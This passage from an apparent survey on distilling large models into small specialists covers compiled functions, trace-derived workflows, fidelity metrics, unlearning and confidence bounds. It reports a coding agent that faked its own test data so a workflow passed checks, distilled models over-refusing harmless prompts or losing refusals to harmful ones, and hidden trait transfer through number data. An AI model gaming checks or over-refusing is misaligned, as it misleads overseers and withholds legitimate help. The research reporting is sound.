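| Program-as-Weights (0.6 billion parameters) | 73.8% | 50.7% |
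| Qwen3-32B with a prompt | 68.7% | 51.9% |
| Python code from a language model | 35.8% | |
| The interpreter with a prompt and no adapter | 9.8% | 32.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their system outperforms Qwen3-32B with about a fiftieth of the memory. But the smaller gpt-oss-20B also did much better than Qwen3-32B, and their system's advantage disappeared on the visitors' descriptions. Part of its advantage on FuzzyBench may come from formatting, since the compiler had learned gpt-5.2's formatting and an exact match requires the same format. When the researchers checked 100 outputs for visitors' descriptions by hand, 65% were correct but only 48% matched exactly.

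The FuzzyBench figures in the table cover only test examples where a second model, gpt-5-mini, produced the same output as gpt-5.2. On all the test examples, Program-as-Weights matched gpt-5.2 only 57.2% of the time. This lower figure better measures fidelity to gpt-5.2. The table's figures are probably more informative for someone who wants the description implemented, because the filter removes many cases where the description was ambiguous or gpt-5.2 was wrong. It probably also removes some hard but valid cases, and it keeps any mistakes the two models share. In a separate check, people who saw only the description and the input gave the reference output in 92 of 100 cases.

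In the ProgramAsWeights documentation, a compiled function for e-mail triage returns "immediate" for a thesis committee's request for a signature by the end of the day, and "wait" for a newsletter about a spring picnic. The function is more likely to fail if it also has to report the exact time of the deadline. Zhang and colleagues found that the small interpreters made errors in calculations and in locating text. The project's page about site navigation describes another test, in which a function had to return the address of the right web page but returned plausible addresses that did not exist, such as "/SDK". A later version returns a label such as "docs" instead.

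Long e-mail threads are another weak point. In one of the project's applications, the interpreter could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program would have to shorten longer threads and might remove the deadline. When the function makes a mistake, the cause may be hard to find because a developer can read the pseudo-program but not the adapter.

### More training for one function

Program-as-Weights spends the same few seconds on an easy function as on a hard one. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, use its output as a starting point and continue training the adapter:

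1. Program-as-Weights produces the pseudo-program and a first version of the adapter.
2. Two larger models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, read the description and write 2,400 different examples of inputs and outputs. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini writes two-thirds of them.
3. The system trains the adapter for 100 steps, so that the interpreter gives a higher probability to the teachers' outputs. The interpreter's own weights stay fixed. Training begins while the teachers are still writing, which saves time.

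Compiling a function this way took 50.9 seconds on the fastest processor tested and 99.2 seconds on the slowest, compared with 3.5 seconds for Program-as-Weights. Having the teacher models write 2,400 examples probably costs very roughly as much as having them answer 2,400 e-mails, so the method suits functions that will run thousands of times.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on FuzzyBench-Hard, which consists of descriptions for which Program-as-Weights had produced no exact matches. The extra training raised accuracy from 22.4% to 83.6%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which ignored harmless differences in format. The typical gain is probably much smaller, because the test includes only cases where Program-as-Weights had failed.

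The choice of teacher seems to matter more than the number of examples. With 3,600 examples from GPT-5.4-mini alone, accuracy on a set of development tasks was 74.6%. When GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the examples, accuracy rose to 85.1%. In a separate comparison, doubling the number of examples from 3,600 to 7,200 raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 86.6%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it may have favoured functions trained on its own answers, although its verdicts agreed with the researchers' on 97.7% of 128 cases.

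The process starts from a specification, but the function is trained to imitate its teachers. If both teachers treat every newsletter as "wait", the function will probably learn to do so too, even if that contradicts the specification. Deng and colleagues warn that functions may inherit the teachers' errors.

The teachers also invent the inputs, so the training data covers only the kinds of e-mail they write. If those e-mails are short and tidy but the real inbox is full of forwarded threads, a high score on the invented e-mails is weak evidence of performance on real ones. A developer with access to real e-mails could have the teachers label some of those instead.

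### Ordinary code

A program is usually much faster than even a small network, and people can read and correct it. Running it on more inputs also adds no model costs. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes rules for assessing company founders and Python code applies them, so assessing 100,000 founders takes no more model calls than assessing 1,000.

Mockingbird, the system of Jia, Obinata and colleagues (2025), in *Mockingbird*, lets a language model do the task for a while before it writes the code:

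1. The developer declares a function by giving its name, the types of its inputs and output, and a description, but writes no code for it.
2. When the program calls the function, Mockingbird sends the inputs to a language model, which answers as if it were the function. Mockingbird records the inputs, the answer and the model's stated reasons.
3. If the developer has supplied the right answer and the model got it wrong, Mockingbird corrects the record. It also asks the model for a note on how to avoid the mistake.
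4. The model reads the description and the records and writes an ordinary function, called a "substitution script". Later calls go to this script instead of the model.

The third step may keep the script from copying the model's mistakes, because without supplied answers the records contain only the model's outputs.

On the task of identifying iris species from flower measurements, the script was right 92.7% of the time and the model 98.2%. The script took 0.0755 milliseconds per flower and the model 1,284, a difference of about 17,000 times. The results on other tasks varied widely. These are for a record of up to 40 calls:

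| Task | Language model | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Who survived the *Titanic* (accuracy) | 77.4% | 73.3% |
| Who will buy insurance (accuracy) | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| Which mushrooms are poisonous (accuracy) | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Price of a used car (typical error) | 28,915 | 113,904 |

An accuracy of 10.1% on a yes-or-no question means the opposite answers would have been right about 90% of the time. At some other record lengths the script did score about 90%, so the language model had presumably written a good rule but swapped its answers. Testing the script on a few cases with known answers would have exposed the problem. The car-price script failed because it used four numerical or yes-or-no facts about each car and ignored text such as the name of the car's model. Jia and colleagues say such text is hard to handle in fixed code.

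An e-mail consists almost entirely of text. When Zhang and colleagues had gpt-5.2 write code to classify messages by urgency, it looked for words such as "right now", "immediately" and "today". Suppose a script answers "immediate" if it finds any of these three and "wait" otherwise. The table applies it to the two e-mails from the documentation and to two more that Zhang and colleagues use to show the problem:

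| E-mail | Right answer | Script |
|---|---|---|
| A thesis committee needs a signature by "EOD" (end of day) | immediate | wait |
| A newsletter announces a picnic next Friday | wait | wait |
| The deadline for a paper is 11:59 and the PDF still does not compile | immediate | wait |
| Today is the last day of a 20% sale | wait | immediate |

The script gets one out of four right. Adding "EOD" and "deadline" to the list would fix two of the errors, but an advertisement can mention a deadline too.

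Code works better when the categories differ in vocabulary. On a standard set of spam text messages, Python code written by a language model scored 86.4% on F1, which penalizes both missed spam and false alarms, and Program-as-Weights scored 80.8%. On Yelp reviews, the code was right only 50.4% of the time, while Program-as-Weights was right 95.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also compared code with Program-as-Weights on 100 FuzzyBench descriptions, with four test examples each. For 33 descriptions, the code failed all four examples, and Program-as-Weights got 63.6% of those examples right. For another 30, the code passed all four, while Program-as-Weights got only 80.8% right. It therefore makes sense to try code first, test it, and use an adapter if the code fails.

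*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes code from a written specification, and the system rejects the code if its outputs do not match known correct ones. On 400 tasks that involved choosing a software function and filling in its inputs, the code passed for 384 and then ran without model calls. The system caught the 16 failures before deployment. On 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned, code that relied on text patterns found only 20.3% of the key fields. When the code could call a model to extract each field, it found 80.0%, the same as a model working alone.

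### Workflows from recorded runs

Some recurring tasks involve a series of actions, such as finding an alarm, changing its time and switching off the others. An agent can do this, but it works out the procedure anew each time. It also leaves a trace, a record of its reasoning, the tools it called and the results. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, turn a set of successful traces into a graph of steps. Each step has one of three types:

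- An *execute* step is ordinary code, such as a calculation or a call to an app.
- A *decide* step asks a model one question with a limited set of answers, such as "earlier" or "later". The system rejects any other answer.
- A *generate* step asks a model for free text or some other value that the system cannot list in advance.

A coding agent writes the graph from the traces, runs it on the recorded tasks and repairs it until it produces the same changes. In an early trial, the agent built its own copy of the music data from the traces and tested one graph against that, so the graph passed the check without doing anything useful. The researchers then added a rule that every value must come from the real system.

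They tested the method on three families of tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The costs are averages and the times are medians:

| | Artists | Alarms | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical request | Follow all classical artists with at least 22 followers | Move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest | Remove all songs released before 2021 |
| Execute steps | 19 | 14 | 13 |
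| Decide steps | 1: which genre | 2: which alarm; earlier or later | 0 |
| Generate steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out tasks solved by the workflow | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Held-out tasks solved by the agent | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cost per run, workflow | $0.000023 | $0.000034 | $0 |
| Cost per run, agent | $0.002247 | $0.001573 | $0.004111 |
| Time per run, workflow | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
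| Time per run, agent | 46 s | 38 s | 62 s |

The song workflow needs no model because code can extract the year and a word such as "before" from the request, then filter a list. The genre is harder because code cannot tell from a word alone that it names a genre, so the artist workflow looks up the genres in the app and has a model choose one. The alarm workflow uses one decision for the type of alarm and another for the direction of the change, though García-Carrasco and colleagues note that code could have handled the direction.

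Most of the saving comes from no longer running the agent. An agent rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far at each step, so a run used about 90,000 input tokens, compared with 452 for the workflow. When the researchers gave the decisions to a large general model instead of a cheap specialized one, the workflow cost seven times as much but still only one-twentieth as much as the agent. Compiling took three to five minutes and cost 4 to 7 cents per family. A workflow paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs, including the cost of the traces.

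The perfect score on held-out tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because thirty successes out of thirty are compatible with a true success rate of 90%. The accounts, users and dates were new to the workflow, but every held-out instruction had also appeared in at least one trace. When the coding agent had only one trace, it treated details of that request as fixed, and the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 tasks and the song workflow 2 of 10. With three traces, both solved all ten. Of the 12 workflows built from ten traces or fewer, 5 contained generate steps, always to extract a detail such as the cutoff year from the request.

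A workflow for e-mail could fetch new messages with an execute step, choose "immediate" or "wait" with a decide step, notify the user with another execute step, and draft a reply with a generate step. Dividing the task this way doesn't make urgency easier to judge, so the workflow's quality still depends on the model that makes the decision. The compiler can also learn too narrow a rule. If every urgent message in the traces came from the user's manager, it might replace the decision with a check of the sender's name, which would label an urgent request from the thesis committee "wait".

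Such mistakes are worse when the workflow does something irreversible, such as deleting the messages it has sorted as "wait". *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) does not produce a workflow if the traces leave the details of an irreversible action unclear. One of its workflows, for requesting money through a payment app, reduced 34 recorded calls to 11 and passed 15 of 21 tests on withheld runs. The failed cases needed a branch that was missing from the other traces, and the workflow stopped and asked for help.

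The three forms can also be combined. The decide step in an e-mail workflow could use an adapter compiled from the description of "immediate", with ordinary code around it. Deng and colleagues built a website assistant this way. Its 28 compiled functions handle tasks such as deciding whether a question needs a link or a written answer, while ordinary code searches the course forum and chooses which function runs next.

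## Measuring how closely the specialist matches

Developers of any specialist have to check how closely it matches the teacher. They can score the match in several ways, and a specialist can do well on one score and badly on another.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest score is *top-1 agreement*, the share of inputs on which the specialist and the large model have the same top answer. Testing a sample of inputs gives an estimate of this share, with a margin of error.

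High agreement can be worthless. Suppose a teacher labels 5 of every 100 e-mails "immediate" and the other 95 "wait". A specialist that labels everything "wait" agrees with the teacher 95% of the time and never finds an urgent message. Another specialist finds four of the five urgent e-mails and raises four false alarms, and its agreement is also 95%:

| | Always "wait" | Second specialist |
|---|---|---|
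| Matches on the 5 "immediate" e-mails | 0 | 4 |
| Matches on the 95 "wait" e-mails | 95 | 91 |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 87.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

We calculate c from how often each model uses each label, assuming that their answers are independent. The second specialist answers "immediate" 8% of the time, so c is 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.878.

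Kappa does not correct for accuracy, and two accurate models will agree more often than chance even if neither copied the other. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way to imitate a different teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Only agreement above the control student's level is evidence of copying. When the teacher was an average of five image networks, the control students often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did.

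### Scores for probabilities, text and numbers

Averaging the KL divergence over the test inputs takes all the probabilities into account, but for language models this can require a lot of computing resources. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *ResOPD* that vocabularies can reach 250,000 tokens, so practical systems often receive only the teacher's few most probable tokens. A common shortcut is to rescale the probabilities of those tokens so that they add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the specialist gives them 0.25 and 0.15. After rescaling, both models have 0.625 and 0.375, so the divergence is zero, even though the specialist puts 60% of its probability on other tokens and the teacher puts only 20% there. Treating all the other tokens as one extra token gives a divergence of 0.33, but this still ignores differences among those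 tokens.

Another score for text is how likely the teacher would be to write the specialist's answers. This favours specialists that always give the teacher's most likely answer. If the teacher answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, a specialist that always answers "yes" has an average log-likelihood of ln 0.6 = −0.51. A perfect copy scores 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67, which is worse. The reverse KL divergence avoids this because it also includes the specialist's own probabilities. It is 0.51 for the specialist that always answers "yes" and zero for the perfect copy.

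For numerical outputs, a common score is the squared error relative to the variance of the teacher's outputs:

Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the teacher's average output. Subtracting this from 1 gives R². The score depends on how varied the region is. If a specialist's temperature forecasts typically differ from the teacher's by 1 °C, the relative error is 1% where the teacher's forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 °C, and 25% where it is 2 °C. Rare large errors also nearly disappear. In the earlier toy example, with 99% of inputs between 0 and 1 and the rest between 1 and 2, the specialist 1.1x has a relative squared error of 4.8% and an R² of 0.95, but its worst error is 0.8.

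### The largest error, and small changes to the input

Rare errors are easier to find by searching for them than by sampling. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) started from test images and searched for small changes that maximised the difference between the teacher's and student's class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they let each pixel change by at most 4/255 of its range. For a student distilled in the ordinary way, the largest gap they found in any class's probability averaged 0.28.

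The true largest gap may be bigger than the one the search found, and only a proof can rule that out. The search settings can also affect which student looks best. On three example images of clothing, the ranking of two students changed with the number of search steps.

Lamb and colleagues also counted the test images on which the teacher and student still agreed under every small change the search tried. They compared the ordinary student with one trained by their method, which finds the nearby image where teacher and student differ most and trains the student to match the teacher there.

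| Test images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary student | Trained on changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.025 | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 68.7% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 60% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 13% | 43% |

These figures come from a search for worst cases, so we can infer little from them about random noise. But ordinary edits can also cause problems. In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella found that distilled models were four times less robust than the originals to minor program changes, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms.

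### Errors over many steps

A specialist that agrees with its teacher on 99% of steps has only about a 37% chance of agreeing on every one of 100 independent steps. Raising that chance to 95% would take 99.95% agreement per step.

Steps are rarely independent. With the same 99% average per step, the share of runs without any disagreement can be anything from 0%, if every run contains exactly one disagreement, to 99%, if the specialist follows the teacher perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and disagrees at every step of the other one. In practice, disagreements seem likely to cluster somewhat, because a confusing e-mail thread tends to cause trouble at several steps, so the 37% figure is probably too low.

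Dependence between steps increases the number of disagreements when one disagreement makes later ones more likely. Suppose the rate is 1% until the first disagreement and 20% at every step afterwards. The chance of completing 100 steps without a disagreement is still 37%, but the average number of disagreements rises from one to about eight. A test in which the teacher writes all the preceding text would not detect this increase. Developers should therefore test the specialist on text it has written itself, just as on-policy distillation trains it on such text.

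Exact agreement can also be too strict a standard for long outputs, because different sequences of steps can do the same job. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, trained on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with that teacher. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but shared only 20.4% of the teacher's "tool signatures" in its successful runs and 19.3% in its failed runs. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help students succeed, but a gap of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

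### Students that could match their teachers but do not

A student with the same design as its teacher can in principle match it perfectly, because it could have the same weights. In 2021 Stanton and colleagues showed that training often falls well short of this. In their tests, a small student network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. But with a 56-layer network and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added synthetic images to the training data.

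There were two main explanations for the mismatch between student and teacher. The student might not have seen enough of the right inputs to learn what the teacher does on others, or training might have failed to make it match the teacher even on the inputs it saw.

To test the first explanation, they used an average of five networks as the teacher and tried many ways of altering or adding images. The best reached 86% agreement, but ordinary cropping and flipping at a temperature of 4 gave 84.5%. They also tested whether reusing the teacher's training images was a mistake, by training teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilling them with the other half. Agreement improved, but even students that saw both halves reached only about 85%.

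The results fit the second explanation better. With 50,000 synthetic images added, a student of the same design as its teacher matched it on only 95% of the images used for distillation. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, the figure fell to 60%. Stanton and colleagues then studied a smaller network with 20 layers, which agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement was lower with a different optimizer.

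Their clearest test changed the student's starting point. They mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights).

With λ at 0.25 or below, the trained student disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a good solution existed, but training could reach it only from nearby. Starting from the teacher's initial weights gave 77.1% test agreement, no better than the 77.2% from random weights.

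More data therefore gives the student more information about the teacher but makes the training problem harder. A small specialist may also lack the capacity to match its teacher. However, the result for digits suggests that high agreement is possible when the region is easy.

Stanton and colleagues had also found that higher fidelity did not reliably mean higher accuracy. In October 2025, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, re-examined this by giving students less data than their teachers had. For each distilled student they trained an identical network on the true labels of the same images. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

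| Student's data as a share of the teacher's | Accuracy when trained on labels | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | 25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 2.1 points |

Across these amounts of data, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly with how much more the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the label-trained student did. Agreement never reached 100%, so the re-examination is consistent with the main 2021 finding that students fail to match their teachers. However, it challenges the view that fidelity has little to do with the benefit of distillation.

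The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A teacher trained on ten times as much data is far better than the student could become by learning from labels, so copying it more closely should help. Stanton and colleagues also found that closer copying helped when the teacher was an average of several networks. Higher fidelity fails to improve accuracy mainly when the teacher is no better than the student could become without it. This matters for specialists because their developers often have few inputs and a much stronger teacher.

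### What an average over the region misses

An average weights each group of inputs by its share of the region. A specialist can disagree with the teacher on every input in a group that makes up 1% of the region and still have 99% agreement. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compared teachers and students class by class on five image datasets. Depending on the dataset and the temperature, as many as 10% to 41% of classes had a statistically significant change in accuracy. Not all of these changes were harmful, and at high temperatures the student could be fairer than its teacher. A developer has to score each important group separately to find out how distillation affected it.

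Agreement also doesn't measure *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%. A specialist can give the same answers as the teacher but with much higher confidence. That would be a problem in a system like NoScope, which uses the specialist's confidence to decide whether to run the teacher. Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was an average of several networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

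Refusals are rare in most data, so they have little effect on an average score. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but weakened the refusals they had already learned, so they complied with harmful requests more often.

Distilled models can also refuse the wrong prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models refused 32% of harmless prompts about moral questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.5%. Yet the distilled models declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, when they often should have admitted they didn't know. They also leaked private information less often than the ordinary models. This comparison did not include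 the teachers, so it does not show which of these behaviors the students copied.

In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest that such differences arise because the distillation data contains few examples of rare behaviour and a student with limited capacity learns the common patterns first. They repaired students with pairs of good and bad answers, plus a penalty for changing the student's outputs on other text. On the students distilled to follow instructions, their measures of ethical judgement and truthfulness improved by 5% to 9% and 2% to 5% respectively, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. The repair aims at good answers, so it may make a student less faithful to a teacher that doesn't give them.

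A fidelity score applies only to the region where it was measured. The toy specialist 1.1x is within 0.1 of its teacher everywhere between 0 and 1, but at x = 10 the teacher outputs 19 and the specialist 11. A specialist can also do better than its teacher outside the region, as the dark-matter formula of Cranmer and colleagues did when predicting the hidden dense clumps. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs can collect some from just outside the region and report a separate score for them.

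### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking case of behaviour outside the region, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a language model that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking three-digit numbers.
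3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

The condition in the original work was that teacher and student start from the same base model, and so from the same weights. A simplified version of the mathematical argument shows why this matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is a small change that produces the liking for cats. On an input x, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards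 the teacher, we take the product with Δ:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

This is never negative for any x. Training the student to match the teacher on number sequences therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student can also acquire the teacher's liking for cats. If the student starts from different weights, JΔ no longer describes the difference between the outputs, so the argument fails.

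Later experiments agree that a shared base model helps, but not on whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits did pass between models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the most systematic test, mostly on models with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more than every control student did:

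| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These counts were all far higher than chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, but without them the effect was usually small. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the main comparison pairs from the same model had no consistent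 advantage.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, although Tang and colleagues observed it with full training in a smaller model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% when tested without a system prompt.

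Filtering the data more carefully may not solve the problem. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. But *Imprinting* (2026) found that students still differed depending on their teacher after the researchers filtered out such tokens, and also after they rewrote the answers.

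The risk that a specialist inherits unrelated traits from the teacher is probably greatest when the two share a base model. A formula with two variables is too simple to store a trait such as a liking for cats. Measuring fidelity on the specialist's input region is a poor way to detect such traits, since a test on number sequences would not include questions about animals.

### Abilities that distillation leaves behind

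Distillation can also remove abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied "unlearning", or attempts to make a model lose an unwanted ability. Existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. They trained a second model, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle very closely, with a KL divergence near zero. But when the researchers trained the oracle and both students on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other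 student, which learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

The two students had nearly identical outputs and very different hidden abilities, so no score based on those outputs could have told them apart.

An oracle is not available in practice, so Lee and colleagues used three standard unlearning methods to suppress the ability, then distilled each suppressed model into a network with random weights. The new networks kept the wanted behaviour and relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the suppressed models did. The results were similar when the researchers kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. One method gave a weaker result in this test because it had also damaged the wanted skills.

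Distilling into a completely new network takes a lot of computation. UNDO, a method that needs less, shrinks the suppressed model's weights, adds random noise and repairs the damage by distillation. More noise makes the removal more lasting but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

These results are compatible with subliminal learning. The cat-loving teacher's preference affects its outputs, even number sequences, whereas a well-suppressed ability barely affects a model's outputs, so a new network trained on them can pick up little of it. The starting weights matter in both cases, and they can also affect fidelity. The 20-layer students of Stanton and colleagues matched their teacher almost perfectly only when they started close to its final weights. A developer may therefore have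 to choose between starting near the teacher's weights, which makes close matching easier, and starting from random weights, which is less likely to preserve unwanted abilities.

### Reporting what distillation loses

Papers on distillation usually report one main score, such as accuracy. In April 2026, Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, proposed that they also include a short "Distillation Loss Statement". (This is not the Wang who built the scheduling specialist.) For each ability c that matters in the intended use, the developer would estimate

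Δ_c = average over x from D_c of d_c(φ_c(f, x), φ_c(g, x)).

Here φ_c is a measurable aspect of the ability, such as whether a model refuses. D_c is a set of inputs that tests the ability, such as borderline requests, and d_c measures the difference between teacher and specialist. Both models can have the same main score even when Δ_c is large.

For the scheduling specialist described at the start, a statement could include the following:

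| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding whether to offer a shift to a caregiver |
| Main score | 8.75% disagreement with the recorded decisions |
| Other ability that matters | Rejecting unsuitable caregivers |
| Inputs that test it | Caregivers whom a professional scheduler would reject |
| Observed loss | Wrongly approves 27.3% of them, against 19.9% for the teacher |
| Welcome difference | Wrongly rejects 2.4% of suitable caregivers, against 9.8% |
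| Consequence for use | A person should check approvals when a bad match would be costly |

The template also asks which relevant losses the developer did not measure and why the known ones are acceptable.

In response to objections, Wenshuo Wang argues that developers should name the losses that matter, even though a specialist is smaller by design and distillation is supposed to lose something. Wang adds that when a teacher's internals are hidden behind a paid interface, repeated queries can still measure its refusals, consistency and use of tools. The template also has a place for differences that are improvements.

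The proposal sets no limits on acceptable losses, because the same calibration error could be harmless in a toy classifier and dangerous in a medical assistant. Developers can therefore choose tests that their specialist will pass, and requiring them to list unmeasured losses only partly prevents this.

Wenshuo Wang cites work by Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, as evidence that this kind of accounting is feasible. They tested distilled code models on programs altered in ways that don't change what the programs do. According to Wang, their method found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy had missed, and under adversarial attacks the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than the teachers' did.

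## Bounding the disagreement rate from a sample

If a specialist for e-mail triage gives the same answer as its teacher on 1,000 test e-mails, its disagreement rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. A developer can use this result to calculate an upper limit, such as "the disagreement rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence". The developer doesn't need to know the right answers, because the test only compares the specialist with the teacher, but does have to collect inputs from the region and pay to run the teacher on them.

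### When the two never disagree

Suppose the true disagreement rate is p and the developer draws n inputs independently from the region. The two models agree on each input with probability 1 − p, so they agree on all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the rate were 1%, they would agree on all of 1,000 inputs with probability 0.004%, so 1,000 agreements are strong evidence that the rate is below 1%.

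To get an upper limit, we choose a small probability δ, such as 5%, and find the rate at which a perfect score would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.299%. For large n, 1 − δ^(1/n) is approximately ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the 95% limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 inputs without a disagreement.

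The 95% confidence level applies to the method, not to any particular specialist. If many developers each tested one specialist this way, at most about 5% of them would get a limit below their specialist's true disagreement rate.

### When they sometimes disagree

Now suppose the models disagree on 20 of the 1,000 e-mails. The estimated rate is 2%, and the upper limit comes from the same reasoning. We look for the rate p at which 20 or fewer disagreements would have a probability of exactly δ. With k for the number of disagreements, the equation is

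Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. A computer can solve this by trial and error, and the answer here is 2.89%. This is the exact binomial limit, also named after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that it should be the standard way to report test results for classifiers.

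Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser limit:

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

| Method (95% confidence) | No disagreements in 1,000 | 20 disagreements in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.30% | 2.89% |
| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 5.87% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 2.73% |

Hoeffding's formula always adds 3.87 percentage points for a sample of this size, because it allows for as much random variation as a rate of 50% would produce. Counts vary much less when the rate is low, as it should be for a good specialist. The formula is still useful for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the binomial equation does not apply.

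The normal approximation has the opposite problem. It treats the count as if it followed a bell curve, so a sample without disagreements gives a limit of zero. Langford points out that no finite test can justify a limit of zero.

Wang's scheduling specialist disagreed with 77 of 880 recorded decisions, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of about 10.5% on its disagreement rate. This assumes that the 880 cases are independent. A single shift can require hundreds of decisions, and if one unusual shift causes many disagreements, the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The problem would be worse for video, where 1,000 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover only 33 seconds and may all show the same bus. Frames picked at random from a month of video would support a limit for that month.

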